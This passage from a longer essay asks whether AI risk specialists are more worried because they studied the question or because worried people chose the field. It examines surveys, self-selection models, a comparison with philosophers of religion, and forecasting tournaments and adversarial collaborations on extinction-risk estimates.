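| | Thought little | Everyone else | Thought a lot | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 621 | 970 | 1,113 | 2,704 |
| Share at 10% or more, as published | 34% | 3% | 71% | 38% |
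| Share at 10% or more, after the swap | 34% | 37% | 41% | 38% |

After the swap, the middle group falls between the other two. The medians are also consistent with the swap if "greater than 10%" in the first table means "at least 10%". This is a small assumption, because Grace and colleagues use the two phrases interchangeably elsewhere in the article.

The explanation is still a guess. Both tables in the January 2024 preprint match those in the journal, so the journal didn't introduce the conflict in typesetting. AI Impacts has put the anonymized responses online, and recounting them would settle the matter. Until someone publishes a recount, the 71% isn't reliable evidence that thinking about AI risk makes researchers pessimistic.

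If the swap is the right explanation, 41% of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. Chance would not normally produce a seven-point difference between groups this large, and the result agrees with the modest difference on the extinction questions. But the effect is small. Even if thinking about the subject caused all of it, only about one researcher in fourteen would have moved from an estimate below 10% to one of 10% or more.

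Grace and colleagues don't claim that it did. They say that more thought presumably improves people's predictions, but warn that "people who think a lot may do so because they are concerned". This is self-selection again, within a sample of ordinary AI researchers. Selection could also hide a real effect of study, for instance if researchers who find the arguments alarming leave the sample by moving to jobs where they no longer publish at AI conferences. The respondents also rated their own amount of thought, so "a lot" may mean anything from a weekend of reading to ten years of work.

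Long experience in AI in general doesn't go with more worry. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 57.8% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. The share was 54.4% among those with at least five years in their current field, 51.4% among those with at least ten, and 48.0% among those with at least twenty. Citations made little difference, as the share was 56.3% among researchers with at least 10,000. More experienced researchers may be less worried because they remember earlier predictions that failed, or because they formed their opinions when AI was much weaker, but the percentages don't show which.

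### Knowing the words and knowing the arguments

Field tried to measure knowledge of AI safety more directly by asking whether people recognized its vocabulary. He emailed his survey to 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, along with about 100 doctoral students and about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts. About 10% (111 people) responded. They rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, then how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

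He found that people who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the tendency towards similar sub-goals described earlier, were less likely to agree that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" (a correlation of −0.23).

In his conclusion, Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and lack of concern strong, but a correlation of −0.23 is weak. Squaring it gives 0.05, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. With 111 participants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.40.

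Other comparisons in the survey show the same pattern. Of participants who knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. The difference is large, but only 23% of participants counted as knowing the term, so the 15% represents about four people.

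The summary of Field's paper also understates how many researchers had heard of instrumental convergence, putting the figure at only 21%. In the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew the term fairly well or very well. Another 16% or so knew a little about it, and 63% had either never heard of it or had heard of it but knew no more.

More seriously, a handful of safety researchers may have produced much of the correlation. Field reports that 9.3% of his participants worked on AI safety. His percentages for the different professions only work out to whole numbers of people if 86 of the 111 participants answered the question about their job, which would make 9.3% eight people rather than about ten. His average ratings for the safety researchers are all consistent with seven people. (Their average agreement that risks are overstated, for example, was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is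 11 ÷ 7.) Most of these researchers had taken part in a single programme in Cambridge, the ERA:AI Fellowship, which also funded the study.

These seven or eight people differed sharply from the rest, at 1.57 compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. They were also much more familiar with the terms, as one would expect of people who had joined an AI safety programme. If their knowledge of "instrumental convergence" was two points above everyone else's on the five-point scale, then by a rough calculation they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.15, well over half of the effect Field found, even if knowing the term made no difference to anyone else's opinion. Calculating the correlation without the safety researchers would show whether any of it remains among the ordinary AI researchers his argument is about.

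The correlation supports Field's suggestion that scepticism comes largely from unfamiliarity only if recognizing the vocabulary is a reasonable measure of careful study. It surely measures something, since a person who has never heard of "instrumental convergence" probably hasn't read much about existential risk from AI.

But people can understand an argument without knowing its name. Although 63% of Field's participants knew little or nothing about the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI, which is more or less the same idea. Some of those unfamiliar with the term must have heard the idea in other words or worked it out for themselves.

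The vocabulary also comes from one side of the debate. The fourth safety term on Field's list, "coherent extrapolated volition", is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for his proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. A student might know the phrase well after a month on internet forums about AI doom, while an engineer who has spent ten years studying why machine learning systems fail might never have needed it. If the test used sceptics' favourite terms instead, sceptics would probably appear to have studied the question most carefully.

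Field's results could also be used to argue the opposite. The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar than the others with the machine learning terms, so a sceptic could say, on similar evidence, that worry stems from unfamiliarity with how AI systems work. Both arguments have the weakness noted earlier, that the concern may have come before the vocabulary.

A better test would ask people to explain the strongest arguments for and against high risk, and have judges from both camps mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. If the people who explained both sides well were also the most worried, this would be much better evidence than recognition of a phrase. It would still not show whether they became worried because they understood the arguments or studied the arguments because they were worried.

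### An experiment with reading

Field also ran a small experiment that avoids this problem. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short passages and asked them to rate the same nine statements before and after reading it. Any difference between the groups afterwards should therefore come from what they read or from chance.

The passages were quite different from one another:

- Stuart Russell's *Myths and Moonshine* is the source of the argument that AI Impacts showed to some of its respondents.
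- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* is a warning about dangerous technology that deals mostly with technologies other than AI.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* describes a dramatic scenario in the near future.
- An article from *WIRED* about blocking malicious uses of AI, which doesn't mention human extinction, served as the comparison.

Participants became slightly more concerned on average after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The passages had similar effects, even though one was an emotional story about the near future and another was an ordinary news article. Field thinks this is probably because participants already had firm and coherent views of AI, as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent.

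Alternatively, the experiment may have been too small to find an effect. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each passage. With groups that small, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between two passages only if it was at least roughly 0.8 to 1 point on the five-point scale. Safety researchers and academics differed by 1.7 points on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. The experiment would probably have detected the effect of a passage that closed half of that gap, but it could easily have missed one that closed a quarter of it.

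The reading also took less than five minutes. Someone who believes that careful study makes people pessimistic can reasonably answer that nobody reverses their view of humanity's future after reading a single page, and that many participants had already heard the main arguments. But the result does count against a stronger belief, common among people who try to spread concern about AI, that most researchers would be alarmed if they saw the case for concern.

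The source of an argument may matter as well as its content. Participants found the passage by Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook, the most convincing of the four. Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers in 2022 about their views on AI risk, and Field took his nine statements from the most common objections in 42 of those interviews. Gates found that the researchers preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to philosophical material. If researchers accept an argument more readily from a respected colleague, a change of opinion after reading could partly reflect trust in the author, which would make it weaker evidence that the argument is sound.

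Some participants read and understood at least one argument for AI risk and disagreed with it. Asked what they found implausible, several objected to extending a trend line into the future. One compared it to using the past growth in the number of transistors on a chip to predict transistors too small to be physically possible. Another wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Field published only a selection of these comments, so we can't tell from them how common such objections are.

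## How self-selection can create or hide agreement

Self-selection alone could explain why risk specialists mostly give higher estimates than AI researchers in general, as it did for the students in the lecture example. Simple arithmetic shows how strong the selection would have to be, and how much less an outsider could then learn from the specialists' agreement.

### A model in which nobody learns anything

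Imagine 10,000 AI researchers who disagree about how likely an existential catastrophe is. The more worried they are, the more likely they are to move into risk research:

| Estimate of the risk | Researchers | Share who enter risk research | Entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,000 | 0.2% | 14 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| All | 10,000 | 1.5% | 154 |

The average estimate is 7.7% among all 10,000 researchers. Among the 154 entrants it is (14 × 1% + 40 × 10% + 100 × 50%) ÷ 154, or about 35%. The median is 1% among all researchers and 50% among entrants. These differences arise even though nobody has learned anything and nine out of ten of the most worried researchers have stayed in their old jobs.

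All of these numbers are inventions, because nobody has measured the real entry rates. The 35% happens to be close to the mean of 34% at the 2026 summit, but that isn't evidence for the model, since other rates would give any average between 1% and 50%. What matters is how much likelier the worried are to enter than the unworried:

| Likelihood of entering for those at 10%, compared with those at 1% | Likelihood for those at 50%, compared with those at 1% | Average among entrants | Entrants giving at least 10% |
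|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 7.7% | 30% |
| 2 times | 4 times | 16.5% | 53% |
| 3 times | 10 times | 24.7% | 70% |
| 10 times | 50 times | 35.2% | 91% |

Fairly mild selection can double the average and turn a minority with estimates of 10% or more into a majority. Getting to 35% takes much stronger selection.

Selection can only gather opinions that people already hold, so the average in this model can't exceed 50%, whatever the entry rates. If a field were full of people who put the risk at 90%, and nobody outside it had ever put it above 50%, they must have changed their minds after they entered. This limit probably doesn't rule out selection as an explanation for opinion in the real field, because about a quarter of AI researchers in the 2024 survey put the risk at 25% or more.

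Selection can also hide how study changes people's views. Suppose studying AI risk halves every entrant's estimate. The specialists' average drops from 35% to about 18%, which is still more than twice the average among all researchers. A survey would show that specialists are much more worried than their colleagues, and many readers would wrongly conclude that studying the risk makes people more worried.

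### What selection does to the evidence

Suppose a specialist says the risk is high. How much this should change an outsider's mind depends on how much more likely the specialist would be to say so if careful study supports that conclusion than if it doesn't.

Suppose a specialist would report high risk with probability 0.8 if study supports that conclusion, and 0.2 if it doesn't. The specialist's report then multiplies the odds that study supports high risk by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. Someone who started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, would move to 4 to 9, or about 31%.

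Now suppose that nearly everyone who becomes a specialist was worried beforehand, so that the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.85. The report multiplies the odds by only 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.1, and the outsider's estimate rises from 10% to 11%. Ten such reports, if they are independent, multiply the odds by about 3. Ten specialists from the selected field therefore provide less evidence than one from the unselected field. Real specialists also read the same papers and talk to one another, which weakens their combined evidence further.

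Disagreement from inside a selected field is much more informative than agreement. A specialist in the second case reports low risk with probability 0.05 if study supports high risk and 0.15 if it doesn't, so one such report divides the odds by 3. This almost exactly cancels the combined effect of the ten colleagues' reports of high risk.

In principle, a large enough survey could make up for the selection. Among 1,000 specialists, we would expect about 950 to report high risk if study supports that conclusion and about 850 if it doesn't, a difference that is easy to detect. But this only works if we know both numbers in advance, and we don't. If selection were so strong that 95% of specialists would report high risk either way, even 1,000 reports would give us no evidence about whether study supports that conclusion.

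### Where the selection happens

In the model, selection happens once, when people enter the field. Real careers have several stages at which worried people may be more likely to continue.

Self-selection is most obvious when researchers decide whether to enter the field of AI risk. A researcher who thinks AI has a 50% chance of ending human control of the future has a strong reason to drop other work. One who puts the chance at 1% might still think the problem is important, but will feel less urgency and may prefer a subject with clearer answers.

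Funding and hiring can then select further for people who are worried. Donors who think the risk is negligible have no reason to pay for research on it, so most of the money probably comes from people who are already worried. Employers may also prefer applicants who care about the mission. An applicant who says in an interview that the danger is probably exaggerated can easily seem unmotivated, even to an employer who wants a range of opinions.

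Some critics go further and say that specialists exaggerate because their jobs and status depend on the risk being high. This argument isn't very convincing by itself. Many specialists have technical skills that would earn them more elsewhere, and AI developers have an equally obvious incentive to play the risk down. Critics could make the same accusation against anyone who studies nuclear war or climate change, whatever the facts. Hiring can skew a field's opinions without anyone exaggerating, if employers favour people who are sincerely worried.

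Social pressure can then bring opinions within the field closer together. If most of your colleagues say 30% and you say 2%, you will be the one who has to defend your estimate. You might move it towards theirs or stop mentioning it. The pressure can also lower estimates, as it did for the researcher in the last section who felt odd about answering 65%. This conformity makes specialists look more united than they are, whichever way it moves the average.

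Who leaves the field may matter as much as who enters it. A risk specialist who concludes that the problem is small has also concluded that their job isn't worth doing. Suppose 100 people study AI risk, and half decide it is small while the other half become worried. If 80% of the unworried half leave for other work, but only 20% of the worried half do, 10 unworried people and 40 worried ones remain. A poll would find that 80% of specialists are worried, although only half of the people who studied the risk reached that view.

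Finally, selective publication can distort the apparent balance of opinion. A researcher who examines an argument for AI risk and finds it strong has material for a paper, while one who finds it weak may just move on. Unconvinced outsiders also rarely spend a year writing a rebuttal. Someone who judged opinion from published analyses would then overestimate how much worry there is. At AI companies the bias could go the other way, because a company may be reluctant to publish a finding that its own product is dangerous.

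These effects multiply. If people at 50% are five times as likely as people at 1% to apply for a job in the field, twice as likely to get it and twice as likely to stay, the ratio of the first group to the second will end up twenty times what it was at the start. The strongest selection in the table, fifty to one, would be extraordinary for a single decision but less so for a whole career.

### Selection for optimism

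The people who build AI may be selected in the opposite direction. Suppose an AI company recruits from the same 10,000 researchers, and the worried ones are reluctant to join. If 2% of those who put the risk at 1% join, along with 1% of those who put it at 10% and 0.2% of those who put it at 50%, the company gets 162 people with an average estimate of 2.7%. The risk specialists' average estimate would then be thirteen times that of the company's staff, even though neither group had learned anything new since they were colleagues.

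AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that self-selection affects forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. "Optimistic" here means expecting it soon, not expecting it to go well. People who think AI will advance quickly are more likely to go into AI, and those who think human-level AI is close are more likely to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across most tasks. We would therefore expect AGI researchers to give the earliest dates even if they had learned nothing about timing from their work.

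The predicted dates fit this pattern. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares public predictions made between 2000 and about 2015. The median date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. AI Impacts concluded that selection could be making experts' dates decades too early, but said that expertise might explain the differences instead. The evidence is also thin, since the 2101 date comes from only about six statements. A separate survey found little difference between computer scientists and other academics.

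AI Impacts also points out that sorting people into groups doesn't cause a bias if we ask everyone. The bias arises when most of the opinions come from one group, and AI or AGI researchers made 29 of the 41 predictions since 2000 in this collection. Similarly, the average over all 10,000 researchers in the model is 7.7% wherever they work. It becomes 35% or 2.7% only when someone asks a single profession and treats its answer as the opinion of everyone who knows the subject.

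The argument about dates does not apply directly to risk. People who expect human-level AI soon may be more worried than average because there is less time to prepare, and some people join AI companies because they hope to make the technology safer. But people who think AI will probably end in disaster are plausibly less willing to help build it. If so, surveys of AI researchers understate how worried a neutral group with the same knowledge would be.

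Forecasting may also have lost people who became worried. Imagine 100 forecasters who all put the risk at 1%. After studying it, 40 of them raise their estimates to 20%, and 30 of those 40 leave forecasting to work on AI safety. The average among the 70 who remain is 3.7%. It would have been 8.6% if nobody had left, so the departures hide most of the increase that came from studying the risk. They also make the two professions appear to disagree more, because the 30 who left are now counted as AI safety workers rather than as forecasters who became worried.

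### Philosophers of religion

Philosophers of religion tend to disagree with the rest of their profession about whether God exists. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a large 2020 survey in which 67% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards atheism and 19% towards theism. In the 2009 version of the survey, 72% of philosophers of religion, who study the arguments about God, were theists, compared with 12% of other philosophers. One could say, as is said about AI risk, that people who study the arguments for God carefully usually conclude that God exists.

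De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, asked 139 philosophers of religion how they came to the subject and whether their beliefs had changed. Sixty-one percent were theists. When explaining their motives, 44% mentioned a religious upbringing, identity or experience, and 33% mentioned philosophical interest. Only ten people, all Christians, said they wanted to defend or spread their faith. There may also be a parallel to selection by employers, since 30% worked at faith-based institutions, though some were religious mainly in name.

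Seventeen respondents had gone from belief to non-belief, and 13 had gone the other way. For the 118 people whom De Cruz classed as theists, atheists or agnostics, we can roughly reconstruct where they started, by assuming that everyone who wasn't recorded as switching sides ended up where they began:

| | Began as believers | Began as non-believers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theists now | 74 | 11 | 85 |
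| Atheists or agnostics now | 12 | 21 | 33 |
| Total | 86 | 32 | 118 |

About 73% began as believers and 72% were believers at the time of the survey. Judging by these numbers, studying the arguments neither created the theist majority nor reduced it.

Changes of mind were still common, but they are easy to misread. De Cruz notes that former believers make up 36% of the non-believers (12 of 33), while former non-believers make up 13% of the theists (11 of 85). These shares seem to suggest that philosophy of religion leads people away from God. The rates of change suggest the opposite, since 14% of those who began as believers lost their belief and 34% of those who began as non-believers gained it. Both calculations are correct. Far more people began as believers, so even a low rate of loss produced many former believers. Counting converts to each side of any debate, including the one about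 AI, has the same problem unless we know how many people started on each side.

Adriano Mannino, quoted in Skeptic Ink's *Philosophy 101 (philpapers induced) #8*, used an earlier version of De Cruz's data to decide whether "expert knowledge" or "selection bias" explained the theist majority. He chose selection bias, partly because most of the specialists were theists before they entered the field. That part of his argument holds up well. He also cited the fact that more of them had moved towards atheism or agnosticism than towards theism, but this evidence is much weaker. In the 2018 figures the split is 17 to 13, and thirty tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven more than half the time.

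De Cruz's respondents volunteered through a mailing list and philosophy blogs, and they described their past beliefs from memory. The survey misses anyone who lost their faith and then lost interest in the subject, or who left for another career. It is good evidence that most philosophers of religion held their views before they specialized, but it can't show how the arguments affect everyone who studies them.

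### What selection doesn't show

Self-selection can explain why a group agrees without showing that the group is wrong. In 1863 enthusiasts in Paris founded a society to promote heavier-than-air flying machines. Presumably everyone who joined already believed that such machines could fly, so self-selection could entirely explain their agreement, but they were right. The model doesn't include a true level of risk, so it can't show whether the people who enter risk research are wrong either. If the true level were 50%, the people who entered would mostly be those who had estimated it correctly.

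Every kind of expert is self-selected to some degree. People who think the stars influence our personalities may become astrologers, and people who think this is nonsense don't. Similarly, people who doubt that planets exist don't become astronomers. Nearly everyone in each profession agrees on these basic beliefs, but we trust the astronomers because their mistakes would show up, for instance if an eclipse didn't happen when they predicted. If self-selection were enough to dismiss a group's opinion, we would have to dismiss the astronomers' opinion too.

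The forecasts of AGI researchers are a good reason not to assume too quickly that a self-selected group is wrong. AI Impacts had reason to suspect that these researchers' median date of 2033 was too early. Since then, the forecasts of AI researchers in general have moved closer to that date, reaching 2042 in AI Impacts' 2024 survey. The questions weren't identical, and 2033 may still prove too early. But the AGI researchers' view now looks less unusual than it did, and knowing how they became enthusiastic about AGI wouldn't have helped anyone predict this change.

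De Cruz argues that self-selection alone gives a philosopher of religion no compelling reason to change their views. A Christian who learns that many colleagues entered the field because they were Christians hasn't learned anything about whether the arguments are sound. This point applies to specialists, who have examined the arguments and can go on relying on them. The calculation above, where selection destroyed nearly all the value of a specialist's report, applies to outsiders who know only how many specialists agree. That number is weaker evidence if most of the specialists already agreed before they entered the field. An outsider who wants better evidence has to look at the arguments too.

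De Cruz worries more about the range of ideas that people in a field consider. Most philosophers of religion have Christian or post-Christian backgrounds, and they have largely ignored possibilities other than Christian theism, theism in general and scientific naturalism. Draper and Nichols (2013), in *Diagnosing bias in philosophy of religion*, also call the field too narrow, as well as too partisan and polemical. AI risk research could have a similar problem if most people enter it after reading the same few authors. They might examine one route to catastrophe in great detail but miss other routes, or reasons why the first one is unlikely. This would be a reason for the specialists themselves to be less confident, whereas their motives for entering the field would not.

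The comparison group may be selected too. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, an essay on the website Reflections on What Matters, argues that selection has shaped the philosophical profession as a whole, so its atheist majority is not a neutral verdict. The same argument applies to AI researchers in general. If they are selected for optimism and risk specialists for pessimism, a neutral group with the same knowledge might well hold views somewhere between theirs, but neither survey shows where.

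### How to tell selection from learning

Recording people's opinions before they enter the field would be the most direct way to separate selection from the effect of studying AI risk. A training programme in AI safety could ask all applicants, including those it goes on to reject, for their probability of existential catastrophe, and ask them again one year and five years later. If entrants were already far more worried than other researchers when they applied, and their opinions barely changed afterwards, selection would be the better explanation. If they began with ordinary opinions and became worried over the following years, that would support the claim that studying the risk causes the worry.

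Such a study would also have to keep surveying people who leave the field. Suppose the average risk estimate among current specialists rises from 20% to 30% over five years. Everyone might have become more worried, or the less worried half might have quit. A survey of those who remain would look the same either way, but emailing a few hundred former specialists would help a lot in telling which happened.

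PhilPapers, which surveys philosophers, offers a partial model by comparing the 2009 and 2020 answers both for the same departments and for the same people. If a department's opinion changes much more than the opinions of the people who stayed, most of the change must come from arrivals and departures. AI Impacts could similarly ask past respondents again to learn whether a rise in the average came from researchers changing their minds or from new researchers with different opinions.

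Among philosophers who answered both times, Bourget and Chalmers found that no answer shifted by more than 5.9 percentage points, the change on a version of the trolley problem. Belief in God wasn't among the ten largest shifts, so its net change was at most about 3 points. This suggests that established philosophers seldom change their minds as a group, although individual changes in opposite directions would cancel out. But the participants already had faculty jobs when they were first surveyed, which is probably too late to see most of the effect of study on their beliefs. Several of De Cruz's respondents had lost their faith as undergraduates.

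Assigning study at random would be the strongest test of the claim that studying AI risk changes people's views. Field's experiment did this, but only with short passages. A training programme with more good applicants than places could choose among them by lottery and later compare those it admitted with those it turned away. Both groups would have wanted to study AI risk, so a lasting difference between them would come from the programme and not from who applied. To reliably detect a rise from 38% to 48% in the share who give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, researchers would need about 390 people in each group, which could mean pooling several programmes over several years. Some of those turned away would also study the subject on their own, making the effect look smaller than it is.

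Even a clear result wouldn't establish the evidence claim, because the course might be one-sided. The organizers could ask worried specialists to write one course and well-informed sceptics to write another, require both courses to cover the best arguments on each side, and assign students to them at random. If each course moved students towards its writers' opinions, the students would mainly be trusting the people who wrote their course. If both courses moved students in the same direction, the arguments themselves would more likely be the cause.

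## Forecasting tournaments and structured debates

No training programme seems to have run such a lottery, but two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute, which researches how to make forecasts more accurate, bear on the same question. The institute paid people to study AI risk and argue about it with others who disagreed. Many of them were superforecasters, recruited for their record of accuracy and not because they were worried about AI. If studying AI risk makes people more worried, their estimates of the risk should have risen.

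Neither study had a comparison group of people who hadn't examined the question, so if estimates had risen, news about AI could have been the cause. Estimates didn't rise, which is evidence against studying the question raising them much, unless the news pushed them down by a similar amount.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity, in roughly equal numbers. (Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so the two numbers are probably the wrong way round.) *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure:

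1. Participants made their first forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions online with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
3. The organizers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated the questions again.
4. Participants submitted new individual forecasts.

Organizers of forecasting tournaments usually reward accurate forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explain in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this works badly for existential risk, because the stakes are extreme, feedback on accuracy is slow, and nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction. For questions about the years after 2030, the organizers therefore asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored them on how close they came. They also gave prizes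 for good written explanations. Participants thus had a financial reason to understand and persuade the other side, but their scores on the distant questions didn't depend on their own estimates of the risk.

These were the final medians for AI:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

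A third group, experts on existential risk in general, gave a median of 4.75% for extinction caused by AI. The statistical intervals the institute published around its medians are easy to misread. They show how precisely the institute knows each group's median opinion, not how unsure the members were or how widely their forecasts varied. A commenter on the institute's announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, pointed out how narrow the intervals were for extinction from all causes. The top of the interval was only twice the bottom for superforecasters, and five times the bottom for the general existential-risk experts.

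Neither question covers a future in which AI leaves people alive but powerless, so the experts' 3% can't be compared directly with the 25% from the 2026 summit. The first row also includes disasters from which the survivors recover completely.

Superforecasters and AI experts disagreed mostly about what would happen after AGI arrived, rather than about whether anyone would build very capable AI this century. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. The two questions differed slightly, because the later one didn't say that AI had to be the cause.

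The debates changed few minds, even among the most active participants. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) calls this the tournament's most puzzling scientific result, since participants had exchanged millions of words and could earn money by persuading one another.

Accounts by participants make it a little less puzzling. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. They often waited more than a week for feedback, and by then they had forgotten most of what they had read. Their dozen teammates were mostly anonymous. Another said that no conversation in an online comment thread had ever changed their mind. AI was also only one of several subjects. The blogger Scott Alexander, writing as an outsider in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction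 before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with many other questions, wasn't enough to absorb them.

### The experts and the reviewers

The experts had applied to take part. Two analysts classified them by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The sample included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students in synthetic biology and think-tank researchers who study existential risk. But Peter McCluskey, a participant, said he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

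About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement, so self-selection may explain part of the difference between the experts' median of 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. The experts also dropped out more often (51%, compared with 19% of superforecasters), and one commenter suggested that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, so their median is a poor guide to what AI experts in general believe. These sampling problems matter less for the claim about cause, which depends mainly on whether the superforecasters changed their minds.

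The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, commissioned reviews of the tournament report. It later used an AI model to compare the published journal article with the reviewers' suggestions. According to that comparison, some changes may have reflected the reviews, but the article left out several major suggestions, including further statistical analysis. The Unjournal added that the reviewers or the model could have been mistaken.

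In the journal article *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the lack of agreement. They think participants mostly looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on long-term questions, where they were in no danger of soon being embarrassed by the result. As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried the others were.

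The extreme long-term forecasts are weak evidence of bias, because someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it greatly exceeds human abilities should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The overestimates are better evidence, because the organizers could check them. After months of debate, the most worried participants still misjudged the opinions they were rewarded for predicting.

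Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to think the risk was lower. Among AI experts in the top fifth on this measure, the median estimate for extinction was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters also had an advantage on this measure because they are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. They were better than the experts at predicting other superforecasters' answers, but about equally good at predicting the experts' answers.

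### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, reality had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the results. Four of the outcomes concerned progress in AI:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
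|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On average, the superforecasters had given these outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the experts had given 24.6%. Language models improved faster than almost anyone in the tournament expected, and this affected all four results, so they aren't independent failures.

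The experts' lead disappeared when the institute counted all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. One reason may be that experts expected rapid change in other fields as well. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Expecting rapid change made the experts more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Taken as individuals, neither group beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

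Most importantly, the participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk they saw. This rules out the simplest way to settle the dispute, which would be to find the best forecasters and adopt their opinion. Neither sceptics nor worried specialists can claim that the better forecasters in this tournament tended to agree with them.

The study doesn't rule out much else. With 169 people, it could have missed a weak correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction. The accuracy score also included questions on subjects such as hydrogen prices, so it measures general forecasting skill better than insight into AI. Either side could still be right about 2100, because skill at predicting a test score three years ahead may have little to do with skill at predicting how humanity will cope with superhuman machines.

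Superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress, but their own answers suggest that correcting this error would raise their estimates of extinction risk only modestly. When they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, they put the chance of extinction at only 1%. Learning that progress is faster than they thought would probably move them some way toward that figure, and further if AGI arrived so early that nobody had time to prepare. It wouldn't by itself bring them close to the experts' 6%, let alone 10%.

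### Two months of argument

The institute designed its second study partly to answer the complaint that tournament participants hadn't engaged enough. The study ran in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

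Each side had eleven people. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and given good reasons for their forecasts. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of them.

The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material on AI risk. Most of them also attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each tried to summarize the other's opinion. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

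| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Worried group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' estimates barely changed, and their median and mean moved in opposite directions. Nearly all the change came from the worried group, where six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. The sceptics didn't necessarily persuade them. Three of the six said they had become more optimistic because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and another had moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that people survive.

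That last change lowered the estimate because the study defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than usual, counting extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years but not a permanent loss of control. The definition doesn't explain the whole disagreement, since the medians for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years were still 32% and 1%.

### Why the two sides disagreed

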